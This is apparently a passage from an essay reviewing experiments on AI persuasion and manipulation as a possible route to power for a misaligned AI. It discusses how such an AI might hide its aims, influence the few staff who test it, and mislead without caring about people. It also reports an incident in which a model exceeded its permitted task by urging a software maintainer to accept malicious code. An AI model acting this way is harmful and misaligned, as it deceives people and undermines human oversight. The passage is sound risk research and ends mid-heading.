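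Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested the explanation more directly by removing one element at a time. The AI tried to talk Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed. With the standard instructions, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without using evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling it to be brief halved the number of words and cut the claims from about 26 to about 18, but belief fell by 13.8 points, so the shorter version worked at least as well as the standard one.

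That result may not contradict the claim-density explanation. In the British experiments, cutting the number of claims to a third reduced the AI's effect by about 4 points, and each further claim seemed to add less than the one before. On that pattern, going from 26 claims to 18 should lower the effect by only 1 or 2 points, and Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7. Both sets of results are compatible with the view that an AI needs some relevant facts but gains less from each one it adds.

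A rival explanation, that AI sounds more certain, has mixed support. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to steer others towards particular answers in a quiz. Quiz takers followed the human persuaders 59.9% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model, 67.5%. Liu and colleagues suggested that the AI won because it expressed more conviction. In the 2026 contest, however, the AI won while using fewer emphatic words than the humans.

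### How much more persuasive could a stronger system be?

If persuasion depends mainly on the number of claims, it is limited by how fast people read. If the pattern in the British experiments continued, tripling the claims again, from 37 to 111, would add another 4 points. But the AI would have to write about 5,700 words per conversation, which would take an average adult more than twenty minutes to read. Text conversations are therefore already fairly close to the point where more volume stops helping, and a more capable system would have to choose better claims or find some other way to persuade.

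From their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points, so how developers train a model may matter more than how big it is. When the researchers combined the best model, instructions and training, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

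These effects are large for one conversation, but far smaller than they would be if the systems could convince anyone of anything. The systems tested also fall far short of a superintelligence. A smooth trend among weaker systems can't rule out that one with a much better understanding of people might find methods nobody has tried. The experiments found no sign of such methods, but they weren't designed to look for them.

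### Donations and petitions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants for money in their fourth experiment, because changing a rating on a screen costs nothing. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI, to a professional canvasser or, in the control group, to an AI about something unrelated. The researchers picked this charity to suit the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for it from 2016 to 2023.

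The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the £1 bonus compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6, which is about £213 and £66 extra per 1,000 people. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. Participants also described the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so an AI can evidently seem warm to people it has no relationship with.

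But the stakes were low, because the participants were giving away part of a bonus they had just received. The canvassers' firm had previously raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, who gave an average of about £36.50 of their own money.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask people in Britain to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 points in another, which used different strategies.

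The claim-density explanation does not hold for these signatures. Facts about the issue changed opinions most but were the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, at 16.2 percentage points. A mixture of all the strategies, including appeals to emotion and help with planning the next step, did best at 23.7 points. The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not noticeably better at getting signatures. However, the researchers had only 15 combinations to compare in one experiment and 8 in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link.

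Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. This suggests that an AI seeking power would find it easier to get sympathizers to act than to turn opponents into activists, though it would first need sympathizers or a cause that already had some.

Ratings measure changes of opinion, the first level on a scale that runs up to control of a society. A signature or a donation of a few pence barely reaches the second level, which requires an act that involves some sacrifice. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could keep directing someone for weeks.

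### What was left after ten months

In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same stances again, most of them about ten months after their conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp just after the conversation to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment got another £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave this time.

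The researchers registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up. Even so, the decline is too steep to be in doubt, and it fits the 2025 results, in which 36% to 42% of the original effect remained after one month. A small effect still survived for most of a year, which would be hard to explain if participants had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

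An AI that needed lasting support would therefore have to keep talking to people, as political parties and churches do. It is still unknown whether the effect would grow over repeated conversations. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, the AI's influence weakened over successive questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. But the AI was steering people towards wrong answers about half the time, so they had good reason to become wary.

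### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Evidence suggests that distrust of machines would not cancel the AI's advantage if its messages were labeled. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message about a policy and told them either that an AI had written it, that a human expert had written it, or nothing about the author. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the labels.

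The same holds for live conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran their test a few days before a rule in the European Union's AI Act took effect that requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. They gave 1,500 British adults the same persuasive chatbot with different information:

| What participants saw | Shift in opinion |
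| --- | --- |
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and its instructions | 6.3 points |

Simply labeling the chatbot as an AI made no difference, probably because at least 98% of people knew that they were talking to an AI even without the label. Explaining the chatbot's purpose to people cut its effect in half.

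It is less clear which part of that account made the difference. Costello and colleagues also told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and it remained about as effective as before. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* describes experiments in which an AI argued for a leading candidate in American, Canadian and Polish elections and moved voters more than video advertisements typically do. These participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The card that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used also quoted an instruction to hide the persuasive aim. Perhaps people accept open advocacy but discount a partner who has been told to conceal something, although the experiment can't separate the effect of revealing the aim from the effect of revealing the instruction to hide it.

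If that is right, an AI can persuade people who don't deeply trust it, as long as they don't suspect its motives. A misaligned AI would have no reason to reveal its real aims, so somebody else would have to discover them and warn people.

### Finding an audience

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers provided the AI with a person who had agreed to spend several minutes reading its arguments, whom it would otherwise have to find itself. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and argue that most research has looked only at the second. In their tests, AI models from 2024 and early 2025 did no better than a video of a human advocate or a campaign advertisement. They estimated that a campaign using chatbots would pay $48 to $74 per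 voter persuaded, compared with $100 by ordinary methods, but would have trouble getting large numbers of voters to talk to a chatbot.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion in conversations that nobody had arranged. The researchers built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, which gave people time to get used to it, the researchers secretly told it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

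Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and by 21 points with the open conversation.

Lack of exposure explains only part of this difference. The chatbot never brought up the subject with about 40% of the users in the covert group, even after the researchers added features to encourage it to do so. The covert instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who heard it because of the instruction, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Lack of exposure therefore accounts for a factor of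 about two, and the remaining factor of about five is due to the weaker message. The chatbot had little room to argue when it mentioned basic income in passing during a conversation about something else. Its remarks on the subject had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation.

Arguing harder would have made the chatbot's attempts to persuade easier to detect. Even at this level, users in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that it seemed biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A more capable AI might find better opportunities to persuade and be harder to detect, but it could not make people interested in politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections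 or voting.

These limits apply mainly to an AI that tries to persuade a whole population. They give much less protection to the few people whose job is to talk to the AI, such as the staff who test it and decide whether to release it. These people have to read what it writes, and the third premise of the standard argument allows for control through "the right few" as well as through the many. But they can ask colleagues or another AI system to check its claims, whereas participants in the experiments heard only one side and had to judge it alone.

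### Persuaders whom people already trust

The human persuaders in the 2026 contest, like the AI, were strangers to their audience. Canvassers who normally talk to people face to face, on behalf of a known charity, had to type to someone who couldn't see or hear them. Neither the humans nor the AI could rely on social bonds or standing. The experiments show that an AI can persuade strangers without a social bond, and that it does so better than human strangers do.

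Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, because messages between friends can be unusually effective. They also say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested. Rapport and a persuader's standing may matter more in a courtroom or a face-to-face meeting than in a text chat. How much more is uncertain, because earlier studies they cite found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text and that skilled, sympathetic listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

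Some evidence suggests that an AI can weaken a belief that a person's friends share. Costello and colleagues had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed, and asked participants how many of the people close to them had said they agreed with the theory. Among the quarter with the most agreement around them, the AI still reduced belief by 7.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did. The average effect across all participants was about 13 points, so friends may have offered some protection, but the difference could also be due to chance.

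Trust in AI made a clearer difference. Across three experiments, people who said they trusted AI changed their views more than those who didn't. But even participants with fairly low trust shifted by nearly 11 points, so a general distrust of AI gives people little protection once they start reading its arguments.

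## Persuading people to act against their own interests

An AI seeking power would sometimes need people to act against their own interests. It might need an official to risk her job by breaking a rule, or a customer to hand over his savings. In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not become much better at persuading people to do such things than skilled people already are.

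### A forecast that could fail

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is a tool, like electricity or the internet, and that people can stay in control of it. The essay predicts that AI will far surpass people at only a few mental tasks, such as chess, where human slowness is a serious handicap. At many others, it argues, unavoidable chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit. Its two examples are forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. It predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at either, particularly humans who work in teams with simple automated tools.

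Chance limits forecasting more clearly than it limits persuasion. Even a perfect forecaster would make mistakes, because no one can foresee events such as a candidate's heart attack. But someone who refuses to hand over their savings usually has a reason, and a better persuader might overcome it. The forecast about persuasion therefore needs a different argument that people are near the limit of persuasive skill.

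Narayanan and Kapoor include the self-interest condition because they think persuasion tests usually require too little of participants. They criticize Google DeepMind's earlier tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, some of which only required participants to say whether they believed a claim. In others, participants could give up a £20 bonus, but the money went to charity, and people often give to charity without pressure. The same objection applies to the experiment in which an AI raised more for Save the Children than professional canvassers did.

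To refute the forecast, an experiment would have to show an AI clearly outperforming trained persuaders, preferably working as a team, at getting people to act against their own interests. It would have to measure what people did, not what they said. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the forecast's wording is imprecise, because they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as impatience. The AI that beat elite debaters at changing opinions lost its lead when researchers slowed it to a human pace, so a defender of the forecast could attribute such a win to stamina. The reason for the lead doesn't matter for safety, though, because the victim of a tireless persuader loses just as much.

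The forecast also leaves open whether it covers only people who know they are harming themselves. Few people will knowingly ruin themselves for a stranger, but human criminals defraud people every day by convincing them that they are making a good investment or helping a relative. If the forecast excludes such deception, it is more likely to be true but much less reassuring.

### Why people may be hard to manipulate

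The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers a better reason than chance to expect a limit. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are far less gullible than most of us suppose. They have what he calls open vigilance, a set of mental habits for checking claims before believing them. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well.

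Mercier argues that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If early humans had usually lost out by listening, natural selection would have favoured those who stopped, and speakers would then have had nothing to gain by talking. People still listen to one another a great deal, so listening must have benefited them, and Mercier thinks it did because they could filter out most harmful messages. He also thinks that people who are too tired or distracted to check a claim properly fall back on what they believed before, which makes them stubborn rather than gullible.

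He supports this with a long record of failed mass persuasion. Americans feared that China had "brainwashed" American prisoners during the Korean War, but only 21 of several thousand refused to go home. Nazi radio propaganda won the party new members, but the economist Maja Adena and colleagues found in 2015 that it worked best where anti-Semitism was already strong and backfired where it had historically been weak.

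Modern political advertising also has small effects. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on votes in American general elections was zero. They found exceptions, for example when a candidate held unusually unpopular views and the campaign worked hard to identify voters it could persuade. In a 2020 study, Alexander Coppock and colleagues tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people and found that, on average, an advertisement moved people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale.

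That is roughly 1 point on a 100-point scale, whereas conversations with AI have moved opinions on policy by about 13 points. The comparison is rough, because most voters have firm views about presidential candidates but few do about the details of a policy. But an AI can answer a person's objections, which an advertisement can't do, so the failures of mass persuasion are weaker evidence about a system that holds a separate conversation with each person.

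The evolutionary argument is also weaker for a new kind of speaker, because it shows only that listening benefited people on average, given the speakers they actually met. A person who could produce 37 relevant facts and figures in a 14-minute conversation would nearly always be an expert, so it was reasonable to treat them as one. That habit is unreliable with a machine that can invent statistics as quickly as it recalls them.

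Grace reaches a similar doubt by asking how far anyone could surpass what people have already achieved in manipulation. Some tasks leave no room for improvement. In noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful player. Grace raises the possibility that manipulation is a little like this, since people have had thousands of years and strong incentives to discover what works.

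AI beat even the best debater, so human persuaders had not reached the limit, at least for changing opinions. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) argues that AI's social influence is well within the human range today but could soon go well beyond the best humans. Linch's earlier *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships and inventing new ideologies. A low limit on what one text conversation can achieve would be little evidence of a limit on those.

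### Beliefs that harm the believer

Adopting a false belief may do no immediate harm but can do harm later. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could create such beliefs as well as remove them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI, which argued for or against it.

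In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version did about as well in both directions. One participant's confidence that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the AI supported the idea with invented evidence.

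Open vigilance should have protected participants better than it did. They thought the AI's arguments were stronger when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one, and their trust in AI also rose more when it promoted one. They had no way to check its claims during the conversation. They also had little to compare the claims with, because the researchers had asked them to name theories they neither accepted nor rejected. People who firmly disbelieved a theory might have resisted more.

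Other results fit Mercier's account better. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. When the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for a theory, but still lowered belief by about 11 points when arguing against one. The increase shrank partly because the AI sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. Accurate claims could still mislead, because the AI could select suggestive facts and leave out the context.

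The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. In a second conversation, an AI corrected the false claims, and average belief fell below its starting point. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. But the researchers knew whom the AI had misled and what it had told them. Outside an experiment, somebody would have to find that out before the false claims could be corrected.

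The choice of AI model made a large difference in the fourth experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them, so belief fell by 14 points. This shows that developers can build a model that refuses to mislead people on request. The result is less reassuring about a misaligned AI, which would mislead people for its own ends.

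Costello and colleagues also asked participants in this experiment to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Sharing a conspiracy theory puts a person's reputation at some risk. Even with the two most effective models, the proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory rose by only about 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Arguments against the theories cut that proportion by 24 points.

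Mercier would expect this gap between belief and action. He discusses "Pizzagate", a false rumour that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring. Many Americans said they believed it, but hardly any did more than leave the restaurant a bad review. One man, however, turned up with a rifle. A persuader who could identify such people in advance would have little need to get the others to act.

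### Small amounts of money

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Without telling them, the researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to promote as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading AI models.

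| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

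The last column shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted really were promoted. People who noticed no bias scored zero. Switching from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself. The large increase came when the AI had instructions to persuade, and the small drop with labels could be due to chance.

The AI's success was most closely linked to making the other books sound worse. It added warnings to their descriptions or made the descriptions short and flat, and it rarely told outright lies. Open vigilance is a weak defence against this, because people can check what a speaker says more easily than they can notice what the speaker has left out. The researchers had also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere.

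Choosing a sponsored book did participants little or no harm. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these books were on average no worse than the others. To measure how much participants valued their choice, the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book. Only 30% to 39% kept the book, depending on the group, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. The differences between groups could be due to chance. In a pilot, nearly everyone preferred $2 to the book.

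Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, since people the AI had persuaded kept their books as often as everyone else. The AI strongly influenced which book people took, but it didn't make them willing to give up more money for it. The researchers had predicted that the chats would increase the number who kept their books. After learning how the promotion had worked, about 5% of the participants who had talked to a persuasive AI switched from the book to the cash.

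Google DeepMind researchers tested manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants talked to the AI model Gemini 3 Pro about investments, public policy or food supplements. The model had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a risky fund. The researchers instructed one version to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, and another to pursue the same goal without deceiving anyone. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

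Afterwards, participants could use part of their bonus to support their choice by investing up to £1 in the mix of funds they had chosen, donating up to £3 to a campaign group, or paying for a trial of the supplement they preferred. Participants in the United States and India had similar options in their own currencies. The table compares the cards with the manipulative version of the AI, using percentages calculated from the researchers' counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side.

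| Topic | Changed sides: cards | Changed sides: AI | Put up money: cards | Put up money: AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investments | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
| Supplements | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

The AI changed more minds than the cards on all three topics, but it clearly affected what people did with their money only when the topic was investments. Even investing wasn't plainly against their interests. Participants believed the money might double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, £1 invested would return about £1.17 on average.

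Manipulative tactics were often unnecessary. In the policy conversations, the version instructed to use them did so in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Yet the two versions were about equally good at getting people to change sides on policy and investments. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, which fits the idea that crude pressure puts people on their guard. The manipulative version did do better on supplements, where 55% of people changed sides after talking to it, compared with 41% for the other version.

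The AI had no personal relationship with anyone in these experiments, but the researchers presented it as a shop assistant or as part of an investment platform, and people expect some help from both. These roles gave the AI something a little like social standing. A misaligned AI that a company had already put in such a role would have the same advantage, but one that contacted people unexpectedly would not.

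Neither team compared the AI with human persuaders, but *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* did, in a quiz that gave people a reason to resist by paying them for correct answers. The AI was better than paid humans at steering quiz takers towards wrong answers, which reduced the quiz takers' earnings. No other experiment has come as close to contradicting the forecast. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants offered a bonus, not trained professionals. The quiz takers also lost money by mistake, because they thought their answers were correct.

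### Health and safety

Experiments can't go much further than this, because researchers can't ethically expose people to serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues used fictional supplements in their health experiments, and no participant took any, so the experiments measured people's preferences and their willingness to give up a small bonus, not their willingness to risk their health.

Evidence about more serious harm comes from real cases. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their predictions "baseless" and argues that events are already proving them wrong. It cites suicides that people have linked to chatbots, including those of a fourteen-year-old and a Belgian man who had talked to an AI for several weeks. It also mentions a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, possibly after encouragement from Replika, a companion chatbot.

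These cases involved real harm. They suggest that talking to an AI for a long time can contribute to terrible decisions, at least for some vulnerable people. But nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot, and the cases include no comparison with trained humans. They also don't show that the AI was pursuing a goal.

The critical reply also relies on the experiment in which GPT-4 usually won debates when it had personal information about its opponent. That experiment measured opinions and compared GPT-4 with ordinary participants, and neither the measure nor the comparison group matches the forecast.

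The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident in which an AI did have a goal. During a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, a model went beyond its permitted task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. A maintainer who agreed would unknowingly damage their own project. This approach hardly needs a social bond, because maintainers regularly consider code from strangers.

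Nobody has yet refuted the forecast as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because no experiment has compared an AI with trained persuaders at getting people to do something that clearly leaves them worse off. But the forecast has lost some of its support, because AI has beaten trained humans at changing opinions and untrained ones at a task where agreeing cost people money. The evidence that people resist is stronger for actions than for beliefs, since they were reluctant to risk their reputations and the AI seldom got them to part with more money. Most of these experiments involved a single conversation with a system that participants had only just encountered, so they can't show how people would respond to one that had given them good advice for years.

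### How AI companies track the risk

AI companies disagree about whether manipulation is one of the most serious risks. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests its models for severe dangers, listed four risks to track: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that act autonomously.

In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off the list and said it would deal with the risk in other ways, including its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework doesn't list persuasion as an area for further research either. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. OpenAI's measures may discourage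 misuse, but none of them would show how persuasive a new model is before its release.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Hacking, rather than persuasion, prompted the revision.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework as a "critical capability level", a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Version 3.1, released in April 2026 and still the latest on Google DeepMind's list in July, keeps the threshold but calls it exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and those changes are likely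 to add to the expected harm on a severe scale.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends only moderate security for a model that reaches this level, because the company expects that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. That seems reasonable for propaganda, which many people see and can discuss. It is less convincing for private conversations with a few important people, where harm could happen quickly and without anyone else noticing. The framework also treats manipulation as something people might misuse a model to do. A separate threshold for models that might themselves undermine human control concerns their ability to understand their situation and get around oversight, and doesn't mention persuasion.

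Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of its four main areas of risk, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

Any company that adopts such a threshold faces the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor identified. The threshold concerns severe harm, but the available tests involve opinions and small sums of money, so someone has to judge how well the results apply to more serious cases. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in Google DeepMind's experiments doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. King adds that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test manipulation where more is at stake, such as in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

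## Manipulating people without caring about them

A manipulator usually has to seem to care about a stranger to get more than a small favour from them. It is less clear whether the manipulator has to feel anything. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone else thinks and feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. A nurse who can tell that a patient is frightened has cognitive empathy. If the patient's fear makes her anxious too, she also has affective empathy.

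Manipulation seems to require only cognitive empathy. A seller who invents a rival buyer has to guess that the customer is afraid of missing out, but doesn't have to share the fear. Sharing it would probably make the trick harder. Jones and Bergen list the ability to reason about other people's minds as one feature that could make AI language models persuasive. They add that these models don't face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that discourage people from lying.

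Nobody has settled whether any AI has feelings, but the argument doesn't depend on it. An AI without feelings could still predict what would comfort or frighten someone, and one that had feelings might have none for the person it was talking to.

### Psychopathy and lying

People with psychopathic traits are the closest human comparison. Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes callousness, dishonesty, lack of guilt and often impulsiveness. Much of the research uses questionnaires that give everyone a score, so many high scorers are students or employees rather than violent criminals.

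*Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies with a total of 5,328 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits tended to have less affective empathy. The correlation was −0.35, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. This moderate link accounts for about 12% of the differences in affective empathy between people.

Researchers disagree about whether psychopathy impairs cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what others feel. According to a popular theory, it doesn't, which would explain how someone can charm people without sympathizing with them. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy* supports this theory, because prisoners' psychopathy scores were unrelated to how well they recognized emotions from pictures of eyes. But *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*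 cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and emotional empathy, and *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* cites a review that found no consistent deficit in either. Psychopathy is therefore only a rough guide to what happens when someone understands feelings but doesn't share them.

Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, tested whether people with psychopathic traits lie more convincingly. Seventy-five adults, in groups of five, took turns giving true or false accounts of their opinions on subjects such as animal testing. The best liars and the best lie detectors could win £50. Psychopathic traits made no detectable difference to how well the others could tell a speaker's lies from the truth. An experiment this small could have missed a slight advantage, but the few earlier studies that Wright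 and colleagues cite had not found one either.

Lying to a stranger takes little talent anyway, because people are poor at detecting lies. Listeners in this experiment judged 51.5% of statements correctly, barely better than guessing, and *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* reports 54% accuracy from an analysis of 247 samples.

People with psychopathic traits seem to lie more often. In *Dark personality traits and deception, and the short dark tetrad (SD4)*, 74 of 751 participants claimed implausibly high scores on a puzzle task, and these 74 had more psychopathic traits on average than the rest. Wright and colleagues found that people who considered lying more acceptable were harder to catch, perhaps because they had practised more.

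A lack of feeling therefore seems to remove a reason not to lie, without making anyone much better at lying. An AI would have to get that skill from somewhere else. AI systems already have some of it, since they have persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories using invented evidence.

### Whether callous people gain power

Callousness doesn't help people's careers much. Landay, Harms and Crede (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined data from 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders but slightly less effective in the role. The advantage in becoming a leader appeared mainly among men.

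Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, followed people for longer. In two studies with 457 and 214 people, they measured the personalities of students at American universities and asked about their power at work some 14 years later. They focused on disagreeableness, which overlaps with psychopathy but isn't the same. Disagreeable people ended up with neither more nor less power than others, while sociable and assertive people had more. Disagreeable people gained power by intimidating colleagues, but lost about as much by being less generous and getting on worse with people. Only a third of the former students in the first study took part again, and they reported their own power, so the results are less exact than they look.

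This fits Grace's view that power depends on allies. Anderson said that alliances generally matter to power in every area of life, although his studies didn't cover electoral politics (Medical Xpress, 2020).

Callous people may also do worse when they deal with the same person repeatedly. The Program on Negotiation's *Negotiating with Difficult Personalities and “Dark” Personality Traits* describes a 2015 experiment in which business students negotiated the sale of a family firm. Students with psychopathic traits took a larger share but found fewer ways to improve the deal for both sides, so they did about as well as everyone else overall. According to the article, this style can become a serious liability over time if it prevents trust.

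Researchers use a game called the prisoner's dilemma to study repeated dealings between people. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, had 60 male students play 40 rounds for small amounts of money. Each player got 2.5 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, he got 5 and the other got nothing. A player always earns more in a single round by defecting, but over 40 rounds two players who always cooperated would earn 100 points each, while two who always defected would earn only 40 each.

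Half the students had high psychopathy scores and half had low ones, and both groups averaged about 74 points. A partner's defection more than doubled the odds that a player would defect in the next round. High scorers retaliated more often than low scorers (78% of the time, compared with 68%) but were no more likely to defect unprovoked. After adjusting for the players' choices and opponents, Balbuena and colleagues found that high scorers earned about half a point more per round, but the advantage disappeared when they played one another.

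Balbuena and colleagues then simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, displaced the habits of both groups of students. A laxer version, which defected unprovoked 15% of the time and let 15% of defections go unpunished, lost to the habits of the high scorers. Exploiters thus did well against unreliable partners but badly against those who rewarded cooperation and punished every betrayal. But retaliators also need to meet one another often enough, because on the average scores they list, tit-for-tat would earn slightly less than its rivals if it made up only 5% of a population that met at random.

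Other experiments suggest that impulsiveness damages cooperation more than coldness does. In *When Do Psychopathic Traits Affect Cooperative Behavior?*, Testori, Kempf and colleagues had 314 people play an online version of the game and found that those with poor self-control were worse at keeping cooperation going. PsyPost's *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior* describes a study in which people with psychopathic traits mainly betrayed partners who were of little value to them. Other players were no more likely to betray them in return or to expect betrayal from them.

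### Which of these limits would bind an AI

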